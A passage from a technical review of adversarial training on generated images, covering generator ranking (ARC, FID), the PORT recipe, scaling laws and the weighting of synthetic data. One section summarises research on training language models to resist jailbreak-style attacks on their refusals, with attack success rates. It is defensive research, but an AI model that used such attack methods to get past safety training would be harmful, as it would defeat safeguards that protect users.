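The discriminators never use class labels, so shuffling the labels of all generated images would leave ARC unchanged but make the images useless for training a classifier. Labels may well have influenced this test, because they came from different sources. StyleGAN, NDA and the two BigGAN variants generate images of a requested class. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN produce unlabelled images, which Sehwag and colleagues labelled with a separate network that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10.

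FID makes most of its mistakes when comparing generators whose labels come from different sources. It picks the better generator in only six of those 12 pairs, no better than chance, but in seven of the nine pairs with the same source. Labels from the separate classifier also went with higher ordinary accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues trained networks without attacks, all three generators with these labels led to accuracies above 92%, while the other four led to accuracies between 84.9% and 91.2%.

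So FID may have failed partly because it cannot measure label quality. ARC cannot measure it either, so its perfect score across the two groups may be partly due to chance. Repeating the test with one classifier labelling every image would help settle this. Label quality matters here because three strong classifiers disagreed on the labels of up to 10% of the DDPM images.

A class-conditional version of ARC would train a separate discriminator for each class, compute the area for each, and average the areas weighted by class frequency. Four times this average is still at most cwd, by the same midpoint argument, and at least 4 · ARC, because the same discriminator can always be used for every class. However, each CIFAR-10 discriminator would have only 5,000 real training images.

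### Later evidence and other measures

No published work appears to repeat the seven-generator ranking on another dataset or with newer generators. A later paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), offers some support for FID. It replaced DDPM images with images from EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of 1.97, and kept the training procedure almost unchanged. With a million generated images and the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.96%, compared with 60.73% in earlier work using DDPM. However, the source of the labels also changed, because the version of EDM used in the paper generates images of a requested class.

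FID may be more reliable for comparing generators within one family than across families. Its feature network is not robust, so a small pixel change can change the features a lot, and different families may leave different pixel-level traces. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) proposes R-FID, which takes the features from an adversarially trained network. R-FID is meant to be more sensitive to visual quality, but visual quality may not track how much robustness transfers.

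The Classification Accuracy Score is more direct. It is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained only on generated ones. In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three variants of a diffusion model scored between 89.2% and 91.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.5% for a classifier trained on real images. Unlike ARC, this score reflects bad labels as well as bad images.

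The robust accuracies in the seven-generator test are the same kind of score with adversarial training added. Measuring them takes one adversarial training run per generator, while ARC takes one for every radius. An engineer with labelled real test images can therefore rank generators directly, probably with less training. ARC is more useful when the real images have no labels, or when the engineer wants to choose individual images by their discriminator scores.

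## Adversarial training on generated data

In the test of seven generators, each classifier learned from generated images alone. Sehwag and colleagues also trained classifiers on real and generated images together, using five image datasets. They called this method PORT, for proxy distributions in robust training.

### The PORT recipe

PORT adds a generator to ordinary adversarial training:

1. Sample a large number of images from the generator. For their main CIFAR-10 results, Sehwag and colleagues used 10 million images from the diffusion model DDPM.
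2. If the generator does not produce images of a requested class, label them with a separate classifier. For DDPM this was the same network as in the seven-generator test, trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images.
3. Fill each batch with equal numbers of real and generated images, and attack all of them.
4. Update the network to reduce γ · (average loss on the attacked real images) + (1 − γ) · (average loss on the attacked generated images), with γ = 0.4.

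With this weight, a real image counts two-thirds as much as a generated one. Sehwag and colleagues chose 0.4 by training a small network at ten values of γ between 0 and 1 and keeping the best value. Training takes twice as long as without generated images, however many there are, because only the batch size increases. That excludes the time spent sampling the images, which only has to be done once. Sampling a million DDPM images took nearly 24 hours on four graphics cards.

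They also tried to remove badly labelled images by discarding those where two labelling networks disagreed and neither was at least 90% confident. This raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Results in 2021

The table gives accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. CelebA contains photographs of faces, divided here into four classes by sex and whether the person is smiling.

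| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | None | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| | StyleGAN | 86.0 | 52.5 |
| | DDPM | 87.0 | 60.6 |
| CelebA, 8/255 | None | 82.4 | 60.2 |
| | StyleFormer | 84.1 | 63.1 |
| | DDPM | 84.8 | 63.4 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 2/255 | None | 54.8 | 28.1 |
| | BigGAN | 54.5 | 28.2 |
| | DDPM | 55.1 | 28.4 |

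The gain of 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 was large for its time. The best earlier network trained without extra data had reached 57.2% with almost six times as many parameters. StyleGAN images made no clear difference, since their 0.6-point drop is within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set.

Some of the other gains depend on the baseline. On CelebA, DDPM images added 3.2 points to standard adversarial training but only 1.5 to a stronger method with the same ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gains were 3.4 and 1.2 points.

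The ImageNet experiment, which showed a gain of 0.3 points, is a weak test of the method. Sehwag and colleagues had only 400,000 generated images to go with 1.2 million real ones, whereas on CIFAR-10 they had 200 generated images for every real one. They also used a small 18-layer network.

PORT also works with training for certified robustness, where a proof guarantees that no attack within a given radius can change the prediction. The proof applies to a classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, so training penalises the network when noise changes its prediction. At an ℓ2 radius of 110/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 58.6% without extra images, 63.8% with 500,000 real ones and 66.2% with 10 million generated ones. The generated images gave higher accuracy than the real ones, but there were 20 times as many of them.

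Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison under attack in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a concurrent paper on the same idea. They trained one architecture with each kind of extra data and reached a robust accuracy of 63.05% with half a million real images and 60.73% with a million DDPM images. Extra real images were still more useful in 2021, but they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its makers have withdrawn because it contained offensive images.

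### Choosing images by discriminator score

The robust discriminators behind ARC can also score individual images. A discriminator estimates the probability that an image is generated, and the image's synthetic score is the lowest estimate for any image within a small ℓ∞ distance of it, here 0.25/255. A low score means a tiny change can make the discriminator classify the image as real.

Sehwag and colleagues sorted 6 million DDPM images by this score, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a small network on each group together with the real images. Networks trained on lower-scoring groups were more robust, with differences of up to 4 points between groups.

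Selection helped much less in the full recipe. The comparison was between the 10 million lowest-scoring images out of 15 million and 10 million random ones. In ℓ∞, selection raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points for the small network and 0.3 for the large one. In ℓ2, the gains were 0.4 and 0.7 points. Using DDPM images without selection therefore accounted for 7.2 of the 7.5 points gained on CIFAR-10.

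One reason is that discarding the worst third of the images changes the average image only a little. If robust accuracy falls steadily by 4 points from the best tenth to the worst tenth, discarding that third should gain about 0.7 points. The measured gains are mostly smaller than that.

The bound in Theorem 1 depends on the whole distribution, not on how realistic each image is, so the theorem does not show that selection should help. Suppose the real inputs of a class are at 0 and 10, with equal probability, and the generated ones are at 0 and 12, also with equal probability. The cwd is 1. If we discard the generated inputs at 12, every remaining one matches a real input exactly, but the cwd rises to 5 because half of the real distribution now has no generated inputs nearby. Images with high scores may be unrealistic, but they may also be the only generated images near part of the real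 distribution.

### When generated images should help

Rebuffi and colleagues began with robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines partway through training. They noticed that this decline disappeared when they added the half million real images. Of the three generators they tried, only DDPM had the same effect.

They also averaged the network's weights over recent training steps and tested the averaged network. Averaging helps most when robustness does not decline during training, so it works well with anything that prevents overfitting. With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.50% by pasting part of one training image into another. That is almost half of the gain from DDPM images, and it requires no generator. For the same network, combining CutMix with DDPM images was no better than using DDPM images alone. For a larger network, the combination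 improved on DDPM images alone by 0.6 points and reached 64.20%.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) gives two sets of conditions on generated images, each sufficient for a network trained on them to be as robust as one trained on the real distribution.

The first set of assumptions is that the labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image and that the generated distribution equals the real one. The two training problems are then identical, so the result follows almost immediately.

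The second set of conditions applies to a network of unlimited capacity and does not require the distributions to be close. The labels must again be right on realistic images. The generator must never produce an adversarial example for the labelling classifier, and must give positive probability to every region that contains realistic images. Training can then reach zero loss under attack on all generated images. Generated images fall arbitrarily close to any real image, so by the triangle inequality the network is also robust on real images, at any smaller radius.

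In the second argument, "some positive probability" could mean one image in a billion, so the argument explains why poor images could help in principle, but not how many would be needed.

Gowal and colleagues tested this with very poor images. They reduced each class's training images to 200 coordinates, fitted a normal distribution, and sampled a million images, which were coloured blurs. Training on a mix of these and 80% real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The standard deviation over ten ordinary training runs was 0.39 points, and they had tried several mixing ratios, so the gain is probably real but small.

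They compared the blurs with images from four generators, adding a million of each and tuning the mixing ratio. To measure diversity, they took 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, the test set and each generated set, and checked which of the three contained the nearest neighbour of each generated image. With an ideal generator, a third of the nearest neighbours would be in each set. If a generator copied its training images, all of them would be in the training set.

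| Generated images | FID | Nearest neighbour in training / test / generated set (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 54.44 |
| Normal distributions | 117.62 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12 / 12 / 76 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15 / 15 / 70 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28 / 27 / 45 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29 / 29 / 42 | 60.73 |

The diversity measure ranks all five sources correctly, while FID misorders only StyleGAN2 and DDPM. However, these two have nearly the same neighbour percentages even though their robust accuracies differ by 2.6 points, so diversity may separate good generators from bad ones without explaining the difference between the best two.

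StyleGAN images added nothing in PORT, while StyleGAN2 images added 3.7 points for Gowal and colleagues, who used a different network, tuned the mixing ratio separately for each generator, and averaged the weights. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so images that don't help in one training recipe might still help in another.

With 100 million DDPM images, a larger network and five times as many epochs, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 65.87% that the same architecture had reached in earlier work with extra real images. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, 5 million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a 152-layer network by 2.3 points after 100 epochs, but only 0.9 points after 200. A 50-layer network gained 0.2 points after 200 epochs.

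### Better diffusion models

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used EDM images in Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe. A large network trained with 50 million of these images reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.11% for the same architecture trained for the same number of epochs with 100 million DDPM images. The EDM network was the first trained with generated images to clearly beat every RobustBench entry that used extra real images, the best of which had reached 66.58%.

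On CIFAR-100, the best result rose from 34.64% to 42.67%. Part of the increase came from longer training and more images. With a million images and equally long training, EDM improved the result by about 5 points.

In their experiments on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with smaller images, the gain from generated images depended heavily on the generator's training data. A network trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 21.56%. Adding images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of the larger gain probably comes from real photographs that were used to train the generator but not the classifier. When a paper reports a large gain from generated data, it is therefore worth checking what data the generator was trained on.

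### Using what the diffusion model has learned

By 2026 the method of Wang and colleagues was still the standard starting point for robust training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a second use for the diffusion model. To remove noise from an image, such a model has to compute internal features that describe the image's content. Their method trains the classifier to have similar features:

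1. Add a little noise to a clean training image, pass it through the diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the features from one of its middle layers.
2. Attack the same image and pass the result through the classifier.
3. Translate the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space with a small extra network.
4. Add a term to the training loss that rewards similarity between the two sets of features.

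The diffusion model and the extra network are not needed after training, so the trained classifier runs no slower. The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | Generated images | Without feature matching | With feature matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31 | 67.86 |
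| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.03 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40 | 51.77 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 51.62 | 52.95 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88 | 55.53 |

Huang and colleagues found that, without feature matching, generated images added 4.9 points for one ImageNet classifier and 3.3 for the other. The gains reported in 2021 were below one point after full training, so the approach can help more on ImageNet than those early results suggested. Huang and colleagues used a newer generator and started from large pretrained vision models, which may explain the difference.

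They describe generated images and feature matching as complementary. This looks right for ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, where feature matching adds about 2 points with or without generated images. For the other ImageNet classifier, the gain from feature matching halves when generated images are added. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 2.4 points to less than one, though that comparison is between different networks. The two methods may partly provide the same benefit.

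One control experiment replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. Matching this network's features gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, compared with 64.09% for the diffusion model's features and 63.35% without feature matching. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough to improve robustness, and learning to generate images seems to matter.

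### What the theory predicted

Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues bounds only the distribution-shift penalty. Gowal and colleagues measured a quantity that closely approximates this penalty. They trained networks on a million generated images and no real ones, then compared robust accuracy on new generated images with robust accuracy on real test images. The difference was 5.7 points for DDPM and 51.6 for BigGAN. In the seven-generator test, DDPM also had the lowest ARC and a BigGAN variant the highest, so the pattern is consistent with the theory. However, nobody has computed cwd for these generators, and good performance from a proxy far from the real distribution would also be consistent with the theorem.

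Generated images improve robustness only if they reduce the generalization penalty by more than the penalty the shift adds. The theorem does not predict that they will, but experiments showed that they can. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, training on DDPM images alone gave 58.4% robust accuracy on real images, compared with 54.4% for training on the real training images alone. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar advantage for a smaller network, 53.1% against 48.7%.

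The recipe's settings also came from trial and error. The bound for a mixture of real and generated data is smallest when there are no generated images, so it can't be used to choose how much weight to give them. The theory does suggest that a worse proxy should get less weight. This agrees with the experiments, in which the best mixture with the coloured blurs had 80% real images, while Rebuffi and colleagues used 30% real images with DDPM.

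Rebuffi and colleagues also obtained almost the same gain from DDPM images without using the theorem. The theorem's contribution was the idea for a way to compare generators, which became ARC.

### Other explanations for the gains

A generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier. Its output cannot contain new information about cats or lorries, so the improvement in robustness must come from how the generator fills the gaps between those images, or from a side effect of training on its output.

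Reduced overfitting is a well-supported explanation for the gain from generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues found that DDPM images stopped robust overfitting, and Wang and colleagues report that EDM images eliminate it. CutMix achieved part of the same gain by varying the real images. For the smaller network, it added nothing once DDPM images were present, as we would expect if both work by reducing overfitting. But preventing overfitting is not sufficient, since Rebuffi and colleagues found that a simpler way of blending images also prevented it, yet gained less than one point.

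Generated images prevent overfitting better than altered real ones, possibly because they are more diverse. In one of Rebuffi and colleagues' comparisons, 84% of images altered with CutMix had their nearest neighbour in the training set, compared with 22% of images generated by a DDPM.

Label accuracy seems to matter less. Gowal and colleagues labelled DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the resulting network reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% when the classifier was 95.7% accurate. The images therefore kept more than half of their benefit even with roughly a quarter of the labels wrong.

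In the same experiment, training on the generated images clearly helped, but the bound does not predict this benefit. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the classes are 10 units apart in ℓ2, as in the earlier example, cwd is about 2.5. This is five times the usual ℓ2 perturbation radius, so Theorem 1 would guarantee almost nothing.

Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason either. Generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and training on them may lead to simpler internal features. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a network trained with generated images needed 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 14 for a network trained without them. The difference is small and comes from only two networks, and they propose the idea for further study.

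### From images to language models

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) applies the same idea to language models that should refuse harmful requests. Their adversarial training usually relies on a small, fixed set of requests. The model learns to resist adversarially altered versions of these but may still fail when someone rewords or translates one.

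The defence uses a text diffusion model to generate many varied requests that the language model should refuse. It then trains the language model to refuse them even under the worst-case small change to its internal representation of the text. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those it gave before this training.

The theoretical justification assumes that the loss under attack stays between −M and M. It also assumes that the diffusion model is faithful, meaning that the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated requests that lead to a given harmful response is at most ε, averaged over harmful responses. The average loss under attack on real requests then differs from that on generated ones by at most 2Mε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, the difference is at most 0.2. This result follows from applying the general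 total variation bound to each response and averaging.

The bound probably doesn't describe the actual training. M may be very large, because the loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which can be very large in magnitude. A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests for each kind of harmful behaviour and kept only the 16 that worked best against the undefended model. Keeping a share s of a distribution moves it a total variation distance of 1 − s, which is 0.984 here. So even if the diffusion model were perfectly faithful, the bound for the selected requests would allow almost any difference in loss.

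The selection nevertheless helped a lot. Against the strongest attack tested, a model trained on the best 16 requests resisted in 78% of cases, compared with 39% for a model trained on the worst 16. Both selections have the same total variation distance from the unfiltered distribution, so that distance cannot explain the difference. Hu and colleagues argue that the best requests are more representative of real harmful requests. If so, the filter corrects the diffusion model's errors, and the assumption that the diffusion model is faithful does not hold.

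They tested two language models on 100 harmful behaviours with five kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Language model | No adversarial training | Best earlier defence | Training on generated requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 77 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 75 | 18 |

Both parts of the method are necessary. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on the generated requests without the worst-case changes, the figure was 88%.

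Most of the method's advantage over earlier defences is against one attack, which draws its requests from the same kind of text diffusion model as the training data. On Llama, standard adversarial training did about as well against the other four attacks. The results therefore show that the method defends against a kind of request that earlier training did not cover, but they are weaker evidence that it defends against requests from an unrelated source.

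The extra robustness also came with lower helpfulness scores on a test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Llama's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as with standard adversarial training. Qwen's fell from 0.75 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 for standard adversarial training.

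## How much auxiliary data to use and how good it must be

Generated images are easy to produce, so an engineer can train on hundreds of them for every real image. Adding more does not reduce the distribution-shift penalty, so at some point a better generator should help more than extra images from the current one.

Theorem 1 cannot locate that point, so the available answers come from large experiments and from theory about simpler problems.

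### A scaling law with image quality in it

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 200 networks on generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted formulas to the networks' loss on real test images under attack. Each network had between 6 and 316 million parameters and trained on 5 to 100 million images, almost all of which it saw only once. The images had seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. Five of these levels came from running EDM with different numbers of denoising steps.

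With N parameters and D images, their main formula is

loss = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third, E(1 + FID)^ε, would remain even if both were unlimited. Here ε is a fitted exponent, not a perturbation radius. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28.

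A straight line converts the loss to robust accuracy, which is about 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The attack behind this line is PGD, which gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. For the largest network, the formula predicts these robust accuracies, in per cent:

| Generated images | FID 6.79 | FID 1.65 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 59.2 | 62.9 | 3.7 |
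| 100 million | 65.2 | 71.0 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 71.2 | 79.1 | 7.9 |

Quality matters more as the number of images grows. Ten million images from the better generator are as useful as 100 million at FID 6.79. Replacing those 100 million with the same number from the better generator would help almost as much as having an unlimited supply at FID 6.79.

The formula should not be used far outside the range of the experiments. Because ζ is negative, the formula predicts that the worse generator is better below about 330,000 images, which is probably an artefact. It also fits poorly when the data include the worst images (FID 35.54).

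Bartoldson and colleagues therefore fitted a second formula to all seven image qualities, in which poor images limit how much a larger dataset can help. By our calculation from its fitted values, the shortage of images and their poor quality contribute equally at a few hundred thousand images for FID 35.54, roughly 30 million for FID 6.79 and over a billion for FID 1.65.

Image quality also affects how best to use more compute. With good images, network size and dataset size should grow at similar rates, so with 100 times the compute, the network should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. With worse images (FID 35.54), the best split for the same increase was a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images.

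### The record and the predicted ceiling

Using these results, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples, about 300 million of them unique, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues. A network less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues' reached 71.59% with the same compute. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

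In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 73.71% network first for CIFAR-10 at this radius. MeanSparse, which modifies that network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers its score to 73.10%. The leaderboard therefore shows no confirmed improvement in nearly two years.

The formula also predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy of about 90%, corresponding to a loss of 0.48 with FID 0, unlimited images and an unlimited network. The second formula gives a remaining loss of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy by the same line. Both numbers extrapolate far beyond the best networks in the study, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, a smaller study from about the same time, also derives scaling laws, but without a term for image quality.

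The benchmark may account for part of the ceiling on robust accuracy. Three members of the research group labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the class on their label, and that some of these clearly showed a different one, so no classifier should be expected to give the original labels for those 727.

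The close agreement between the two figures may be luck, since one comes from three people and the other from a long extrapolation. But if the attack does change what some images show, better generators cannot remove this part of the error.

### Why FID works here but failed to rank generators

When Sehwag and colleagues tested seven generators, FID ranked them only slightly better than chance. Bartoldson and colleagues, however, successfully predicted the loss from FID, even for two sets of images left out of the fit, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76.

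This is probably because images from the five EDM settings differ in fewer ways than those from the seven earlier generators, which also differed in type and in the source of their labels. Across the EDM settings, fewer denoising steps give worse images and a higher FID, so the number of steps would probably have predicted the loss just as well.

The scaling study hardly tests FID across different kinds of generator. Its three best sets each come from a different generator, but their FIDs are so close (1.82, 1.76 and 1.65) that the formula predicts a difference of only 0.4 points in final accuracy between the first and the last.

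The formula ranks two of the earlier generators in the wrong order. StyleGAN had an FID of 2.92 and DDPM 3.17, so the formula gives StyleGAN an advantage of about half a point with unlimited data. In the actual test, robust accuracy was 8.1 points higher with DDPM images. FID is therefore a reasonable guide for deciding how long to run a diffusion model, or whether a new version is worth using, but a poor one for choosing between a diffusion model and a GAN.

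### The best ratio of generated to real data

The scaling law comes from networks trained only on synthetic images, so it does not show how to combine them with real ones. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani et al.) studies this question for accuracy without an attacker.

Training minimises (1 − λ) times the average loss on N real examples plus λ times the expected loss on the synthetic distribution. Using the expected loss treats the synthetic data as unlimited, and λ/(1 − λ) stands for the ratio of synthetic to real examples. The argument uses stability, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting classifier's loss on any input.

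1. The loss on real data differs from the loss on the mixture by at most a constant times λ · W2, where W2 is the distance between the real and synthetic distributions.
2. Only the real part of the training loss depends on a finite sample, and its weight is 1 − λ. If replacing one real example changes any loss by at most s, the expected sampling error is at most (1 − λ)s.
3. More synthetic data reduce the influence of each real example, so s falls as λ rises.

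The resulting bound on the expected real loss is, up to constant factors,

R* + λξW2 + (1 − λ) · L^(2d/(d+2)) · Δ^(2/(d+2)), with Δ = c₁R*/λ + c₂/(λN) + c₃W2.

R* is the lowest loss that any available classifier can achieve, L is a Lipschitz constant for the classifiers, d is the intrinsic dimension of the real data, and ξ and the c's are other constants. As λ increases, the second term grows and the third shrinks. Shidani and colleagues conclude that the error is U-shaped in λ, with the best value between the extremes. They also conclude that λ should be 1 if the synthetic data are perfect.

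For images, the bound is too loose to find the best λ. If d = 26, every constant is 1, R* = 0, W2 = 0.1, and the real data are unlimited, then Δ = 0.1 and Δ^(1/14) ≈ 0.85, so the bound is 0.1λ + 0.85(1 − λ). This is smallest at λ = 1, which would mean discarding all the real data even though they are unlimited. The bound has a minimum between 0 and 1 only if ξW2 exceeds the stability term at λ = 1, which it usually does not when the distance is small and the dimension is high.

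Their analysis of kernel regression, a simpler method that fits smooth functions, gives a clearer result. The best number of synthetic examples rises when the real labels are noisier and falls when the generator is less accurate. It grows roughly like N^(3/4), where N is the number of real examples. With 16 times as many real examples, the best number of synthetic ones is about 8 times as large, so the best ratio of synthetic to real examples roughly halves.

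### Brain scans and CIFAR-10

The clearest evidence for a U-shaped curve comes from brain scans. Shidani and colleagues trained a network to mark multiple sclerosis lesions on 100 real scans plus between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. As they added more synthetic data, the loss on held-out scans fell and then rose, and it was lowest at about two synthetic examples per real one. When they stopped the diffusion model early, which left noise in the synthetic images, the curve became sharper and the best ratio of synthetic to real data fell.

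With raw pixel values, the kernel theory predicts a best ratio of 1.958, very close to the observed 2. After the data is rescaled to unit variance, which is common practice, the predicted ratio is 0.12. This sensitivity, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation, makes the close match weak evidence for the formula.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 500 real images and up to nine times as many generated ones. Accuracy rose with the number of images from a good generator, but levelled off or fell with noisier generators. This suggests that quality matters, but the results do not show a clear U-shaped curve.

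In both tests, the generator was trained on real images that were not in the classifier's training set. For CIFAR-10 there were 50,000 of these, 100 times as many as the classifier was trained on. The gains therefore come partly from extra real data, as they did when Wang and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet for TinyImageNet.

Shidani and colleagues recommend between one and two synthetic examples per real one in most cases. This advice may not apply to adversarial training, because it needs more data. The best robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues was trained on seven generated images for every real one. The bound does not apply directly either, because it assumes a smooth loss, and the worst loss under attack can have kinks.

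### Whether too much generated data must do harm

A U-shaped curve is not inevitable. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Functional Data* (Qi, Dai and Zhu, 2026) compares two bounds on the error of a method that trains on m synthetic examples alone. The older bound contains a penalty proportional to m times the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions. Each synthetic example can differ from its real counterpart with probability equal to that distance, so the chance that at least one differs grows with m. If the distance is 0.01, the penalty reaches its maximum at 100 examples.

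Qi and colleagues use W1 to show that, for stable methods, the penalty does not grow with m. For example, if moving one of m examples by a distance r changes the loss by at most cr/m, then moving all m by W1 on average changes it by at most c · W1, however large m is. More synthetic data would then lower the error to a plateau without raising it again. They prove the penalty result for ordinary risk on data that consist of whole curves, such as a year of daily temperatures.

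The scaling law has the same shape, since its loss never rises as images are added. When the error does rise, one possible cause is too much generated data relative to real data.

### Amount and weight in adversarial training

*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) separates these two effects for linear and logistic regression under attack. An ordinary classifier trained on n₁ real examples first labels n₂ generated ones, and adversarial training then uses both sets. The extra loss has two main parts, one from the imperfect labels and one from the generator's wrong input distribution.

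In these models, generated examples add nothing to ordinary training, because their labels only repeat what the first classifier already learned. They can help in adversarial training, because the most robust model also depends on how the inputs are distributed. The error from wrong labels also matters less relative to the other errors as the attack gets stronger. This fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that DDPM images kept more than half their benefit when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

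In a simplified form, the generator cost is

(n₂/(n₁ + n₂))² · b² + v/(n₁ + n₂),

where b measures the generator's bias and v is the variance from a single example. More generated examples reduce the second term but move the first towards b². If each generated example instead has weight w, the total pull of the generator depends on wn₂. We can then multiply the number of generated examples by ten and divide their weight by ten. The bias stays the same and the random error falls.

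For example, let n₁ = 1,000, v = 1 and b = 0.05, and set the cost with real data alone to 100:

| Generated examples | Cost with equal weights | Cost with the best weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | 90 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 113 | 78 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 71 |

If real and generated examples are weighted equally, the loss is lowest at 250 generated examples and then rises. With the best weight, it keeps falling as generated examples are added, but never below 71. At a million generated examples, the best weight makes them count together as much as 400 real ones. Xing and colleagues prove that, with the optimal weight, more generated data always help, even if the generator is poor.

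Many training recipes already set the amount of generated data separately from its weight in training. PORT, for example, gives real images a fixed share of each batch and of the loss, so adding generated images to the pool does not reduce the influence of the real ones.

Xing and colleagues tested weighting on a task of telling aeroplanes from cars, with 1,000 labelled images. Half of the extra images showed aeroplanes and cars, and the other half came from unrelated classes, to imitate a poor generator. Robust accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

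| Extra images | Equal weights | Best fixed weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| 2,000 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| 4,000 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| 18,000 | 86.2 | 87.5 |

The dip at 2,000 images with equal weights is within the noise across ten runs, but weighting helped at all the larger sizes. An algorithm that adjusts the weight early in training did about as well as the best fixed weight and didn't need a separate run for each candidate weight.

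The main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the real training data, which is false for a generator trained on the same images. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer networks. These are still very different from the deep networks in the image experiments, so an engineer will have to find the weight by testing.

### Why a closer generator may not give a better classifier

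The class-by-class distance between real and generated data might seem a natural way to decide how much generated data is safe. Abeykoon and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. If a share α of the data is synthetic and the loss has Lipschitz constant L, a fixed classifier's average loss on the mixture differs from its loss on real data by at most

α · L · Σ over y of π_y · W1(real class y, generated class y),

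where π_y is the frequency of class y. This is the analogue for ordinary loss of Sehwag and colleagues' result for mixtures, and halving either the synthetic share or the distance halves the possible distortion.

Abeykoon and colleagues compared two generators on tasks that included predicting, from map data, which of seven forest types grows on a plot of land. On this task, the generated data's average distance from the real classes was 0.054 for the GAN with a Wasserstein objective and 0.060 for an ordinary GAN. The table gives the macro-F1 score for two kinds of classifier with the most added data. This score averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones, and higher is better.

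| Added data | Random forest | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.791 | 0.754 |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.792 | 0.706 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 0.792 | 0.655 |
| Interpolated real examples | 0.818 | 0.749 |

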